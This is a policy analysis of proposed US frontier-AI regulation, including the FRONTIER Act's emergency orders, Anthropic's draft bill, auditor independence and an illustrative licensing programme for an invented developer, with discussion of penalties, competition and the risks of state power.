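The bill licenses verifiers rather than developers. Large developers must register, disclose their main owners and pay a fee before they may develop or operate a frontier model, but the bill gives the government no grounds for refusing a complete registration. A developer that hasn't registered can be fined $10,000 a day, a trivial amount for a company that spends billions.

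### Emergency orders

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from weapons, from crimes or cyberattacks that a model commits on its own, or from a model escaping human control.

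The bill defines "imminent" as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A model on sale today could pose a present risk even if the disaster might not happen for years, so a Secretary could apply the power more broadly than most readers would expect from the word.

The Secretary first issues a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days and can take effect immediately if there is no time to warn the developer. The developer has ten days to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and show enough evidence to support the order. A final order needs written findings, lasts up to 90 days and can be renewed on new findings. The Secretary must publish final orders, with redactions, and notify Congress of every order within three days. Violations carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and deliberate ones can lead to ten years in prison.

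In June 2026 the export letter took Anthropic's models offline without a public explanation or a set end date. An order under the bill would have to include a reason and conditions for lifting it. The bill would also make these orders the only way for the government to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But officials could still cite another reason, such as the danger that an item would reach a foreign military, and argue that the bill didn't apply.

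It is unclear whether the June case would have met the bill's test. The technique that worried officials let Claude Fable 5 find software flaws, and Anthropic found that weaker models could find the same ones. The bill's clause on weapons covers only help that isn't publicly available, so Anthropic could have argued that help anyone could get from a rival model didn't count. But officials could have cited the bill's separate exclusion for public information, which applies only if people can get the information from a source other than an AI model like these. Officials would at least have had to answer Anthropic's argument at a hearing.

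Emergency orders would do little about published weights, because an order binds the developer, its affiliates and anyone knowingly working with them, but not unconnected people who have already downloaded the model.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has shared a draft AI safety bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the draft as early, private and based on a framework that the company published in June. That framework covers only companies that train very large models and have either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each company and have 72 hours to report an imminent danger.

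The main difference from the FRONTIER Act is that only a judge could halt a model.

| | Export letter of June 2026 | FRONTIER Act as introduced | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | The Commerce Secretary | The Commerce Secretary | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |
| What danger justifies it | A national security risk, which the letter didn't explain | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | The same amount of harm, but only from biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control |
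| When a court gets involved | Only if the company finds grounds to sue | After a final order, or earlier on constitutional grounds | Before the model stops |

Under the FRONTIER Act, a company's model could be suspended for 45 days before a court considered an ordinary challenge, more than twice as long as Fable 5 was offline. If a judge had to approve the suspension first, the judge could reject a weak case immediately, and officials would find it harder to punish a company they disliked.

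Requiring a judge's approval to suspend a model would cause delay, but the delay may be small. American judges can issue temporary orders within hours when someone shows them an urgent danger. A judge would find it harder to assess a technical claim about a model that quickly, especially if the evidence was secret. A legislature could instead let the Secretary suspend a model for a few days and require a judge's approval for anything longer.

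Anthropic would benefit from this limit, since the government shut down its models in June. The company's draft would also prevent all other federal agencies from suspending a model. Anthropic's interest doesn't weaken the argument for letting a judge decide, but Congress has reason to look closely at the draft's list of dangers, which omits chemical and nuclear weapons. The FRONTIER Act includes both.

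### After the November elections

The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), but it had not become law by early December. Bills that haven't passed expire when the new Congress meets in January, so the Act's supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both houses of the new Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

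Trahan has been rewriting the bill. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes. Her version would expand incident reporting and require audits of "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help build new ones with little human involvement. It would override only state laws less strict than the federal one.

The bill's limits on state law could decide whether it keeps Republican support. The July version would stop states from enforcing rules that place new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. California's two auditor laws might remain enforceable because they regulate auditors rather than developers.

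A single federal law would spare developers several overlapping audits, and the federal government has intelligence about foreign hackers that states lack. But if federal officials enforced the law weakly, no state could fill the gap. The July version would also override state law as soon as it took effect, while its own compliance audits would start a year later. If Congress passed it in December 2027, Illinois would lose its first audits and federal ones wouldn't begin until December 2028. The bill could avoid this by leaving each state duty in force until the federal replacement starts.

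Trump could veto any of these bills. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so if everyone voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The Associated Press reports that lawmakers haven't agreed on whether a federal law should override state laws or on which safety proposals to combine. Nat Purser of AVERI is more optimistic about a federal law than she was a year ago, partly because states are pressuring Congress.

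### Is there a standard to audit against?

Critics object that an audit makes little sense without an agreed standard. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, raised this in a 2025 letter about AB 1405, telling the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee that AI auditing was still developing and that audits were costly. The Illinois law, for example, refers to generally accepted auditing standards, which accountants have spent decades writing, but nobody has an equally settled way to decide whether a frontier model is safe.

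The objection applies less to compliance audits. An auditor doesn't need a theory of AI safety to find out whether a company tested a model when it said it would, or how many people can copy the weights. Existing lists of security measures, such as the one defence contractors have to follow, would also give auditors a starting point for checking how well the weights are protected.

This objection has more force against the FRONTIER Act's assessment of safety measures. Under the bill, measures are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring people $5 billion in benefits but might enable a cyberattack that causes $100 billion in damage. If the chance of the attack is 1 percent, the expected damage is $1 billion and the model passes. If the chance is 10 percent, the expected damage is $10 billion and the model fails. No existing test can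 reliably distinguish those two probabilities, so two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions.

Fathom, a non-profit that sponsored SB 813, argues that the bill's strength is its flexibility, because AI changes too quickly for fixed rules and competing verifiers will improve their methods if the government holds them accountable for results. This might work for frequent, visible failures, but catastrophes should be rare, so a careless verifier could keep its licence for years before anything went wrong. Developers would also choose their own verifiers, which can reward leniency, as the accounting scandals showed. The Under Secretary could counter this by using the bill's power to order a second assessment and comparing the results.

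### Are there enough qualified auditors?

A frontier audit requires people who understand AI models, state-backed hacking and how organisations make decisions. Few people know even two of these fields well, and AI developers can pay them more than an auditor can.

The shortage of auditors should be easier to manage than the Pentagon's because there are so few developers to audit. The FRONTIER Act also lets a verifier subcontract parts of the work, so a security firm could test the protection of the weights while biologists tested the model. The requirement to hire a licensed verifier does not begin until a year after the first verifier with room for a client is licensed. But the bill's compliance audits begin a year after it becomes law, whether or not there are enough good auditors. Illinois also has a fixed start date for audits.

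Strict independence rules will further reduce the supply of verifiers. Most experts on frontier models have worked for a developer, received its funding or used its free computing credits, as METR did. The bill requires verifiers to show they are independent of the AI industry. If the Under Secretary interpreted this as a ban on any past connection, almost nobody would qualify. A ban on current financial ties, with a waiting period for former employees, would leave more people eligible.

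To attract verifiers, the bill also protects them from lawsuits over catastrophes, except when their wilful misconduct kills or seriously injures someone. Without some protection, few firms could get insurance for this work. But a negligent verifier would risk little more than losing its licence, which the government might hesitate to revoke while verifiers are scarce. Congress could instead cap what a negligent verifier has to pay, which would keep the risk insurable and still give verifiers a financial reason to be careful.

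## How one programme could combine the three tools

No law in the United States or the European Union yet requires a frontier developer to hold a licence, pass an outside audit and meet a fixed security level. Politicians, researchers and developers have proposed parts of this combination since 2023.

### Licensing proposals from 2023 to 2026

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable AI work and be able to revoke licences. In September the subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework for AI laws that included a licensing regime. Between the hearing and the framework's release, Anderljung and colleagues described three building blocks for regulation: a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators can see what developers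 are doing, and a way to make developers comply, such as licensing or an authority that punishes violations.

Interest revived in the autumn of 2026, after AI agents broke into several organisations' systems. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, proposed federal charters for AI companies on October 1. On October 7 Senator Maria Cantwell published a framework built on standards and audits, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. On November 30 Anthropic's Dario Amodei set out five principles for legislation. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, summarises them.

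| Proposal | What would need permission | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2023 | AI work above a certain level of capability | Safety standards, tests for dangerous abilities, independent audits |
| Anderljung and colleagues, 2023 | Releasing a frontier model, and possibly developing one | Risk assessment, outside scrutiny, monitoring after release |
| Blumenthal and Hawley, 2023 | Developing advanced general-purpose models, and models for some high-risk uses | Risk management, testing before release, incident reports |
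| Jayapal, 2026 | Operating as an AI company, and releasing a high-risk system | Federal testing, sworn safety statements every quarter, a shutdown switch that inspectors can trigger |
| Cantwell, 2026 | No licence, but auditors must verify safeguards before release | Federal standards, continuous testing, access for auditors |
| Amodei, 2026 | Nothing by default, but the government could block training, internal use or release | Risk assessment before training, tests by agencies or licensed outsiders |

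Jayapal's proposal goes furthest. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that Congress would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more, while a new authority would approve smaller ones. Each charter would need renewal after ten years. Charters would also cover many issues besides dangerous models, including union representation, copyright and the use of personal data. A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both. According to Saxena's *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* (2026), Jayapal said in December that Amazon would have to sell one or the other.

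Her framework isn't yet a bill, and it doesn't define "AI company", so a small firm that adapts an open-weight model can't tell whether it would need a charter. Letting Congress decide on large companies also seems unwise, because legislators have no special ability to judge a company's security and every applicant would have a reason to lobby them.

Amodei's principles are narrower but cover earlier stages of a model's life than most previous proposals. The government could use a defined procedure to stop a company from training a model or using it internally. Testers would try to breach the security protecting the model's weights. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) likewise argue that governments can constrain development and deployment in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

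Most of these proposals are lists of duties, which can make it hard to see how much one duty depends on another. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, makes this point about a federal blueprint that OpenAI published in June 2026. For example, an auditor can't start work until someone has written a standard and decided which companies it covers. Following one company through a whole programme makes the order of the steps clearer.

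### From the threshold to the licence

Larkfield is an invented company that spends $3 billion a year on AI research and wants to start training a new model in June. The dates and figures in this example are illustrative.

Larkfield comes under the programme because it spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research, a threshold that Anthropic's draft bill also uses. Legislators could instead base the threshold on the computing power used to train a model, as California and the EU do, or on the model's tested abilities.

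On February 1 Larkfield applies for a licence to train and hold frontier models. Like a laboratory that works with dangerous pathogens, it names a responsible official and lists its sites and everyone who will have access, and the government checks those people's records. It also submits a security plan, which becomes binding once the authority approves it, as at a nuclear plant. Legislators would have to decide which agency receives the application. Smith suggests the Commerce Department, which has experience with export controls and AI testing, or the Energy Department, which runs national laboratories and guards nuclear secrets, while others want a new agency.

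The authority then sets a security level. Judging by Larkfield's earlier models, the new one will probably be good enough at hacking to interest foreign intelligence services, so its weights will need protection at RAND's SL4. Larkfield may begin training at SL3, but it has to test the model at fixed points and stop training if the model reaches an agreed level of hacking ability before the SL4 measures are ready. The EU's Code of Practice similarly lets developers phase in protection as a model becomes more capable. Because tests can miss abilities, the agreed level of ability should be well below what would be dangerous.

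The authority would face a harder choice if the forecast showed that a model would need SL5 before any developer could achieve it. It could forbid the training until a developer could, or accept weaker protection and the risk that a state will steal the model.

In March the authority assigns Larkfield an auditor and pays the fee from a pool that all developers contribute to. A second team repeats some of the checks without warning. Both features come from the pollution trial in Gujarat. An expert panel convened by California's governor suggested in November 2026 that the state also consider assigning auditors. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) quotes METR employee Rif Saurous, who told state senators that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers.

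Larkfield's auditor finds that 34 people can copy the weights, although the security plan allows only 20. Next, a team of government hackers tries to steal a dummy file as large as the real weights, in an exercise modelled on the mock attacks at nuclear plants. The hackers get 3 percent of it out through a backup server before Larkfield notices. Legislators would have to decide whether intelligence agencies should provide these hackers. The agencies know best how other states attack, but Larkfield's foreign customers may not want American spies inside its network.

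On May 1 the authority grants the licence on the condition that Larkfield removes the 14 extra people's access and fixes the backup server before it puts any weights on the system. The Pentagon's conditional certificates for defence contractors work similarly, but with a much longer deadline.

The authority had a fixed deadline of 90 days, one of the safeguards courts look for when a licence may restrict speech. The law also has to provide for a missed deadline. If approval were then automatic, a company could gain by submitting more paperwork than the staff could review in time. Automatic refusal would let officials block a company by doing nothing. A judge could instead order the authority to decide within a week.

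### From release to appeal

Larkfield finishes training in September, with the SL4 measures in place. The authority has already examined the company, so it reviews only the new model's abilities and filters. In October, banks, power companies and makers of widely used software get access so that they can fix flaws the model finds. Other customers follow 30 days later. Executive Order 14409 provides for a similar period of early access. *Check Before Launch*, a paper from the centre-left think tank Third Way, also proposes early access for those who defend critical infrastructure, and a time limit on any decision to block or release a model.

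Someone has to choose the early users, and a bank that gets the model a month before its rivals can use it for commercial advantage as well as defence. The authority could publish the criteria and admit every company that meets them.

Larkfield would need separate permission to publish the weights. The authority could refuse only if the model added a serious danger beyond those posed by what people can already download.

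In January an engineer's account sends an unusual amount of data to an outside server. Larkfield reports this within 48 hours, the limit that the Californian panel recommended in place of the state's current 15 days. Pathogen laboratories must report accidents even when nobody falls ill, and an AI law could similarly cover attempted thefts. It could also cover changes that aren't incidents. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), wants developers to disclose every quarter how far they have automated their own research, and report any material change within four business days. Legislators would have to decide which reports to publish and when, since other attackers could learn from an early report about a weakness that still exists.

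Larkfield assures the authority that only test data left the building. Inspectors examine the logs themselves, because some of the assurances that the owner of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant gave its regulator were false. Meanwhile, the authority suspends part of the licence for ten days, and Larkfield has to disconnect the affected site from outside networks and stop training there.

Customers can still use the model from another site, because switching off the service wouldn't retrieve a stolen copy. If someone had found a way round the model's filters instead, the authority would have restricted the service and let the training continue. A law that offered only a complete shutdown would do unnecessary damage in both cases. The Californian panel wants the state to be able to order an emergency shutdown when a company won't contain a dangerous system, and wants large developers to show they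 can carry one out. Officials could test this with a drill.

Larkfield appeals on the second day. A judge reviews the confidential logs in private, and the government has to justify the order, as Mark and Scher recommend for refused licences. The logs show that 40 gigabytes left the site. The whole model is 1,000 gigabytes, and a thief using both shortcuts RAND describes would still need about 125. The judge lets the site reconnect on the sixth day with a lower cap on outgoing data.

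The law would have to specify whether a suspension stays in force during an appeal. If an appeal automatically lifted it, a thief could finish stealing the model before the case was decided, but a company could lose weeks to a mistaken order if the suspension always continued. A short suspension that expires unless a judge extends it would limit both risks, though the judge would need technical advice from someone independent of both sides.

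### When does compliance pay?

Larkfield could save money by secretly skipping some of the security measures. A company that cares only about money will comply if the chance of detection times the penalty is greater than the saving. Suppose the saving is $100 million and the authority has a 25 percent chance of finding out. The penalty then has to exceed $100 million ÷ 0.25, or $400 million. All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

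| Chance of detection | Penalty needed to outweigh a $100 million saving |
|---|---|
| 5% | More than $2 billion |
| 10% | More than $1 billion |
| 25% | More than $400 million |
| 50% | More than $200 million |

Better audits allow smaller penalties. If unannounced checks raised the chance of detection from 25 to 50 percent, half the fine would deter violations equally well.

The maximum fines in current laws look low by this measure. California's limit is $1 million per violation, so even if detection were certain, the state would have to count more than a hundred violations to outweigh a $100 million saving. Under the EU's AI Act, a company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million. With a 25 percent chance of detection, the expected fine is €75 million, which is still less than the saving if a euro is worth about a dollar.

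Suspending the licence could cost a company much more than a fine. If Larkfield earns a profit of $20 million a day from its model, suspending sales for more than 20 days would cost it over $400 million, and no legislature would have to approve a fine of that size. The cost also grows with the size of the company. A suspension can also stop the violation, while a fine alone leaves the weak security in place.

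But regulators hesitate to close profitable businesses. If the authority suspended the licence in only half the cases it detected, the suspension would have to last more than 40 days to deter Larkfield equally well. Regulators are especially likely to hesitate when a company has large debts or contracts. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, and that it can't cancel about 80 percent of this. A company in that position would keep paying for idle computers during a suspension, so it would have a strong incentive to comply, but officials would worry more about bankrupting it. The authority needs fines for ordinary violations and suspensions for weaknesses that expose the weights or endanger the public.

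The Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal's *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026) argues that fines neither repair the damage nor "truly deter" companies from repeating it. The point about deterrence is too strong as a general claim, because a large enough fine with a good chance of detection would change companies' incentives. The point about damage is better, because no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed thousands of people. Penalties therefore have to apply to poor security or missing tests before anyone gets hurt.

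The calculation also treats the company as a single decision-maker. A manager who expects to leave before anyone discovers the problem may get a bonus for the saving and never pay the penalty. Jayapal's framework addresses this by making executives sign the quarterly safety statements under penalty of perjury. In The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), she adds that executives could face criminal consequences for reckless or repeated offences.

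Penalties can also discourage companies from reporting break-ins. Suppose reporting a break-in costs Larkfield $50 million in repairs, fines and lost customers, and the authority would discover a concealed break-in 25 percent of the time. Larkfield would do better to conceal it unless the total cost of being caught exceeded $200 million. The authority can make reporting more attractive by reducing fines for companies that report promptly and by punishing concealment more heavily.

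### Companies, models or uses

The programme starts with Larkfield's spending rather than with a particular model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the main argument for this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They want the law to cover large developers, with their activities examined as a whole.

They begin with the weaknesses of computing thresholds. California's SB 1047, vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That month, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that works through a problem before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the threshold. Models of this kind also do better with more time to think, so they can become more capable without more training.

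Computing power is hard to count, too. If a training run fails and the developer restarts it from an earlier point, lawmakers have to decide whether the repeated work counts twice. Developers also use AI models to generate training data, and a regulator could include or exclude the computing power used to produce it. A company near the threshold would choose whichever method kept it below, and officials would spend their time checking its calculations.

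As computing gets cheaper, a fixed computing threshold starts to cover ordinary models. An agency could raise it, but by then training methods may have changed so much that computing power is a poor indicator of danger. Inflation and industry growth will slowly bring more companies above a fixed spending threshold, but an agency can adjust a sum of money more easily than it can redefine training.

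Regulating the company also suits security. Larkfield's staff vetting, network and research secrets are the same whichever model it is training, and an insider could sabotage several models at once. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American companies develop frontier AI, so a regulator could get to know each one.

However, a spending threshold can miss a dangerous model from a small company. A team might train a model on the answers of a better one, or add hacking skills to an open-weight model, for a tiny fraction of $1 billion. Companies might also divide their spending among subsidiaries, so the law would need to count affiliated companies' spending together. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't exclude rules for particular models. The programme could use spending as the normal trigger and let the authority designate an unusually dangerous model from a smaller developer, as the European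 Commission can.

Others would rather regulate how AI is used. A hospital would need to show that its diagnostic system was accurate, and a bank that its lending system didn't discriminate, while developers could train whatever they liked. Supporters say this leaves developers free to experiment. Ball and Ramakrishnan see a place for use-based rules, but reply that such rules can burden the economy more than rules for developers, because thousands of businesses have to comply and some will avoid AI altogether.

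Such rules work well when the user is a known organisation that wants to obey the law, but they do much less about the dangers licensing is meant to address. Building a biological weapon is already illegal, and someone who steals a model to build one won't apply for a permit to use it. A hospital regulator also never inspects the building where the weights are stored.

Another option is to drop prior permission but keep the checks. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes California's SB 53 as an approach in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies verify what they say. This approach responds to a dilemma for the state, which may fix bad rules in place if it acts too early and may act too late if it waits for evidence. For a closed model with good monitoring, checking after release may be enough because the developer can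 still withdraw the model. Prior permission is easier to justify for steps that nobody can undo, such as publishing the weights or training a very capable model in a poorly protected building.

### Would licensing protect the largest companies?

Altman's 2023 testimony raised suspicion because a company that is already ahead can afford the legal costs of new rules and can benefit if they make it harder for others to catch up.

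Much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If a licence, its audits and the required security cost $60 million a year, Larkfield would spend 2 percent of its research budget on them, while a company with a $200 million budget would spend 30 percent. Investors might then refuse to fund the smaller company, and only companies that were large when the law passed would remain in the market. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) finds that five leading developers have called for regulation and that some of their competitors have opposed those calls.

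The simplest reply is that the smaller company in this example falls below the spending threshold and wouldn't need a licence. But a company that spends $950 million a year could face a sudden $60 million bill if it grew past the threshold. The authority could phase in the duties, starting with registration and a basic security check. It shouldn't lower the security level for a small company whose model is as dangerous as Larkfield's, because a thief will choose the easier target.

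Shared facilities could reduce the cost without weakening the protection. If the authority licensed data centres separately, as Smith suggests, a new developer could rent space in one that inspectors had already approved. It would still have to vet its own staff, but it wouldn't need its own guards, shielded rooms or specialised hardware. This arrangement works only if the data centre's owner offers fair terms. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computing power and also develop models, so the law might have to stop them from refusing or overcharging competitors. Jayapal's plan to separate infrastructure from AI systems addresses that conflict, but it would break up companies whose combined operations may also be efficient.

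The Californian panel proposes a surcharge on the fees that developers pay to auditors, to help fund CalCompute, a public computing service. Third Way wants safety rules to be light enough not to deter responsible competition. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, would have a new expert agency promote competition as well as enforce safety tests. That agency could notice when a safety rule served mainly to exclude rivals. It might also be tempted to approve a newcomer with weak security to add a competitor, so the law should specify which goal comes first.

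None of this fully removes large companies' advantage. A licensing law is still worth having if it covers a few developers whose models could do exceptional harm, but it would be hard to defend if it applied to every company that trains a useful chatbot.

### Can the regulator stay independent and competent?

Hot Air argues that Amodei's proposals would let evaluators with financial and personal ties to Anthropic decide the AI industry's future. Its claim that Anthropic and its associates control all the relevant institutions goes well beyond the evidence it offers. But evaluators' ties to developers are a real problem, whichever company is involved.

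Disclosure of these ties, random assignment and repeat checks would help. Who runs the regulator also matters. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a body modelled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under government supervision. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea. An industry body could hire experts quickly and pay them well, but its members would be the companies it was supposed to restrain. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, two or three could dominate it. A public agency would be less exposed to this pressure, although politicians can weaken it through its budget and appointments, as they have done to the American accounting regulator.

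The government also lacks people who understand frontier AI. In June 2026 Dean Ball, who co-wrote the paper on regulating companies, wrote in Hyperdimensional that nobody he knew in the Trump administration had experience of frontier AI. Senior officials had hired someone who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic to head the government's AI testing centre, then dismissed him within days. Ordinary federal hiring takes about 100 days, according to the legal research institute LawAI. If an authority began recruiting when Larkfield applied, its 90-day deadline would pass before the first specialist arrived.

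The government used one of its faster hiring procedures for its Tech Force programme in 2026. Applications closed on February 2, and one report said the first fellows might start in March. The number of staff needed is also manageable. If ten developers each required a team of 15, the authority would need 150 specialists. At $400,000 a year each, including equipment and support, they would cost $60 million a year, or $6 million per developer. Developers could pay this through licence fees, as nuclear companies pay for their regulator's time. Salaries might still be far below what developers offer, so the authority would probably lose staff regularly and have to limit how soon they could work for a company they had inspected.

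These numbers are based on a licence that covers a few severe dangers. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Ball objects that frontier AI creates too wide a range of risks for one licensing body to handle. Jayapal's charter is vulnerable to this objection because it covers everything from escaped models to surveillance pricing. Larkfield's licence is less vulnerable, since other agencies would still deal with discrimination, copyright and consumer fraud.

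### Developers abroad

As with encryption in the 1990s, an American licence wouldn't bind a foreign developer, so holding back Larkfield's model would achieve little once someone abroad had published an equally capable one.

This objection is much stronger against release licences than against security rules. A foreign company that steals Larkfield's weights gets a model it couldn't yet build, so protecting the weights slows down a competitor instead of helping it. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing American models, though he offers no public proof. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, he points out that nobody in Congress likes the prospect and suggests a law requiring companies to fix their security before they train more powerful models. Congress could pass this security requirement before the rest of the programme.

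Release rules need cooperation between governments. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes that allies recognise one another's reviews, so that Larkfield wouldn't have to repeat the same tests in London and Tokyo. Each country would then depend on the weakest reviewer in the group, so the members would need to inspect one another's work.

Broader agreements would try to include rivals as well. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an international agency to harmonise and monitor national approvals, supported by a separate agreement on advanced chips modelled on the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of models, security and company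 governance, and could pause development above a computing threshold. Both China and the United States would have to let outsiders check their most valuable technology. Cantwell's suggested direct line to Beijing for serious AI incidents would be a much smaller commitment, and the two governments could set it up without agreeing on any licensing rules.

### Too much power for the state

A government that can decide who trains and sells the most capable models could misuse that power. Officials might favour a company that supports the president, delay one that refuses to work with the military, or keep the best models for the intelligence services. Ball considers a licensing regime "too deep a concentration of power" over a technology with so many uses, and would leave much of the verification of safety claims to private organisations. The Center for American Progress objects to giving any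 president sole control over frontier models, although it supports a framework set by Congress.

The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic showed that this danger can exist without a licensing law. A statute that names the dangers it covers, sets deadlines and gives a judge the final say could leave officials with less freedom than they have now. But Congress would also have to close off the older powers. If officials could still turn to export law whenever a judge ruled against them, the new licence would add to their power.

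In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects governments to take control of frontier AI in some form because the security risks are real. He therefore looks for security measures that distribute some power instead of concentrating all of it. Larkfield's programme could do this by having one agency test the security and another decide on the licence, with a judge able to overrule both. Infrastructure operators outside the government would get early access under published criteria. The inspectors would examine the weights only on Larkfield's premises and never take a copy, so the programme wouldn't give the state a store of every company's best models.

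Dividing power among agencies makes decisions slower, and the agencies may blame each other after a mistake. Secrecy is harder to solve because much of the evidence about hacking or biological weapons has to stay confidential. The public would often have to rely on a judge or a congressional committee to notice abuse. Officials could at least publish how many licences they refused or suspended, how long each decision took and how often a court overruled them.
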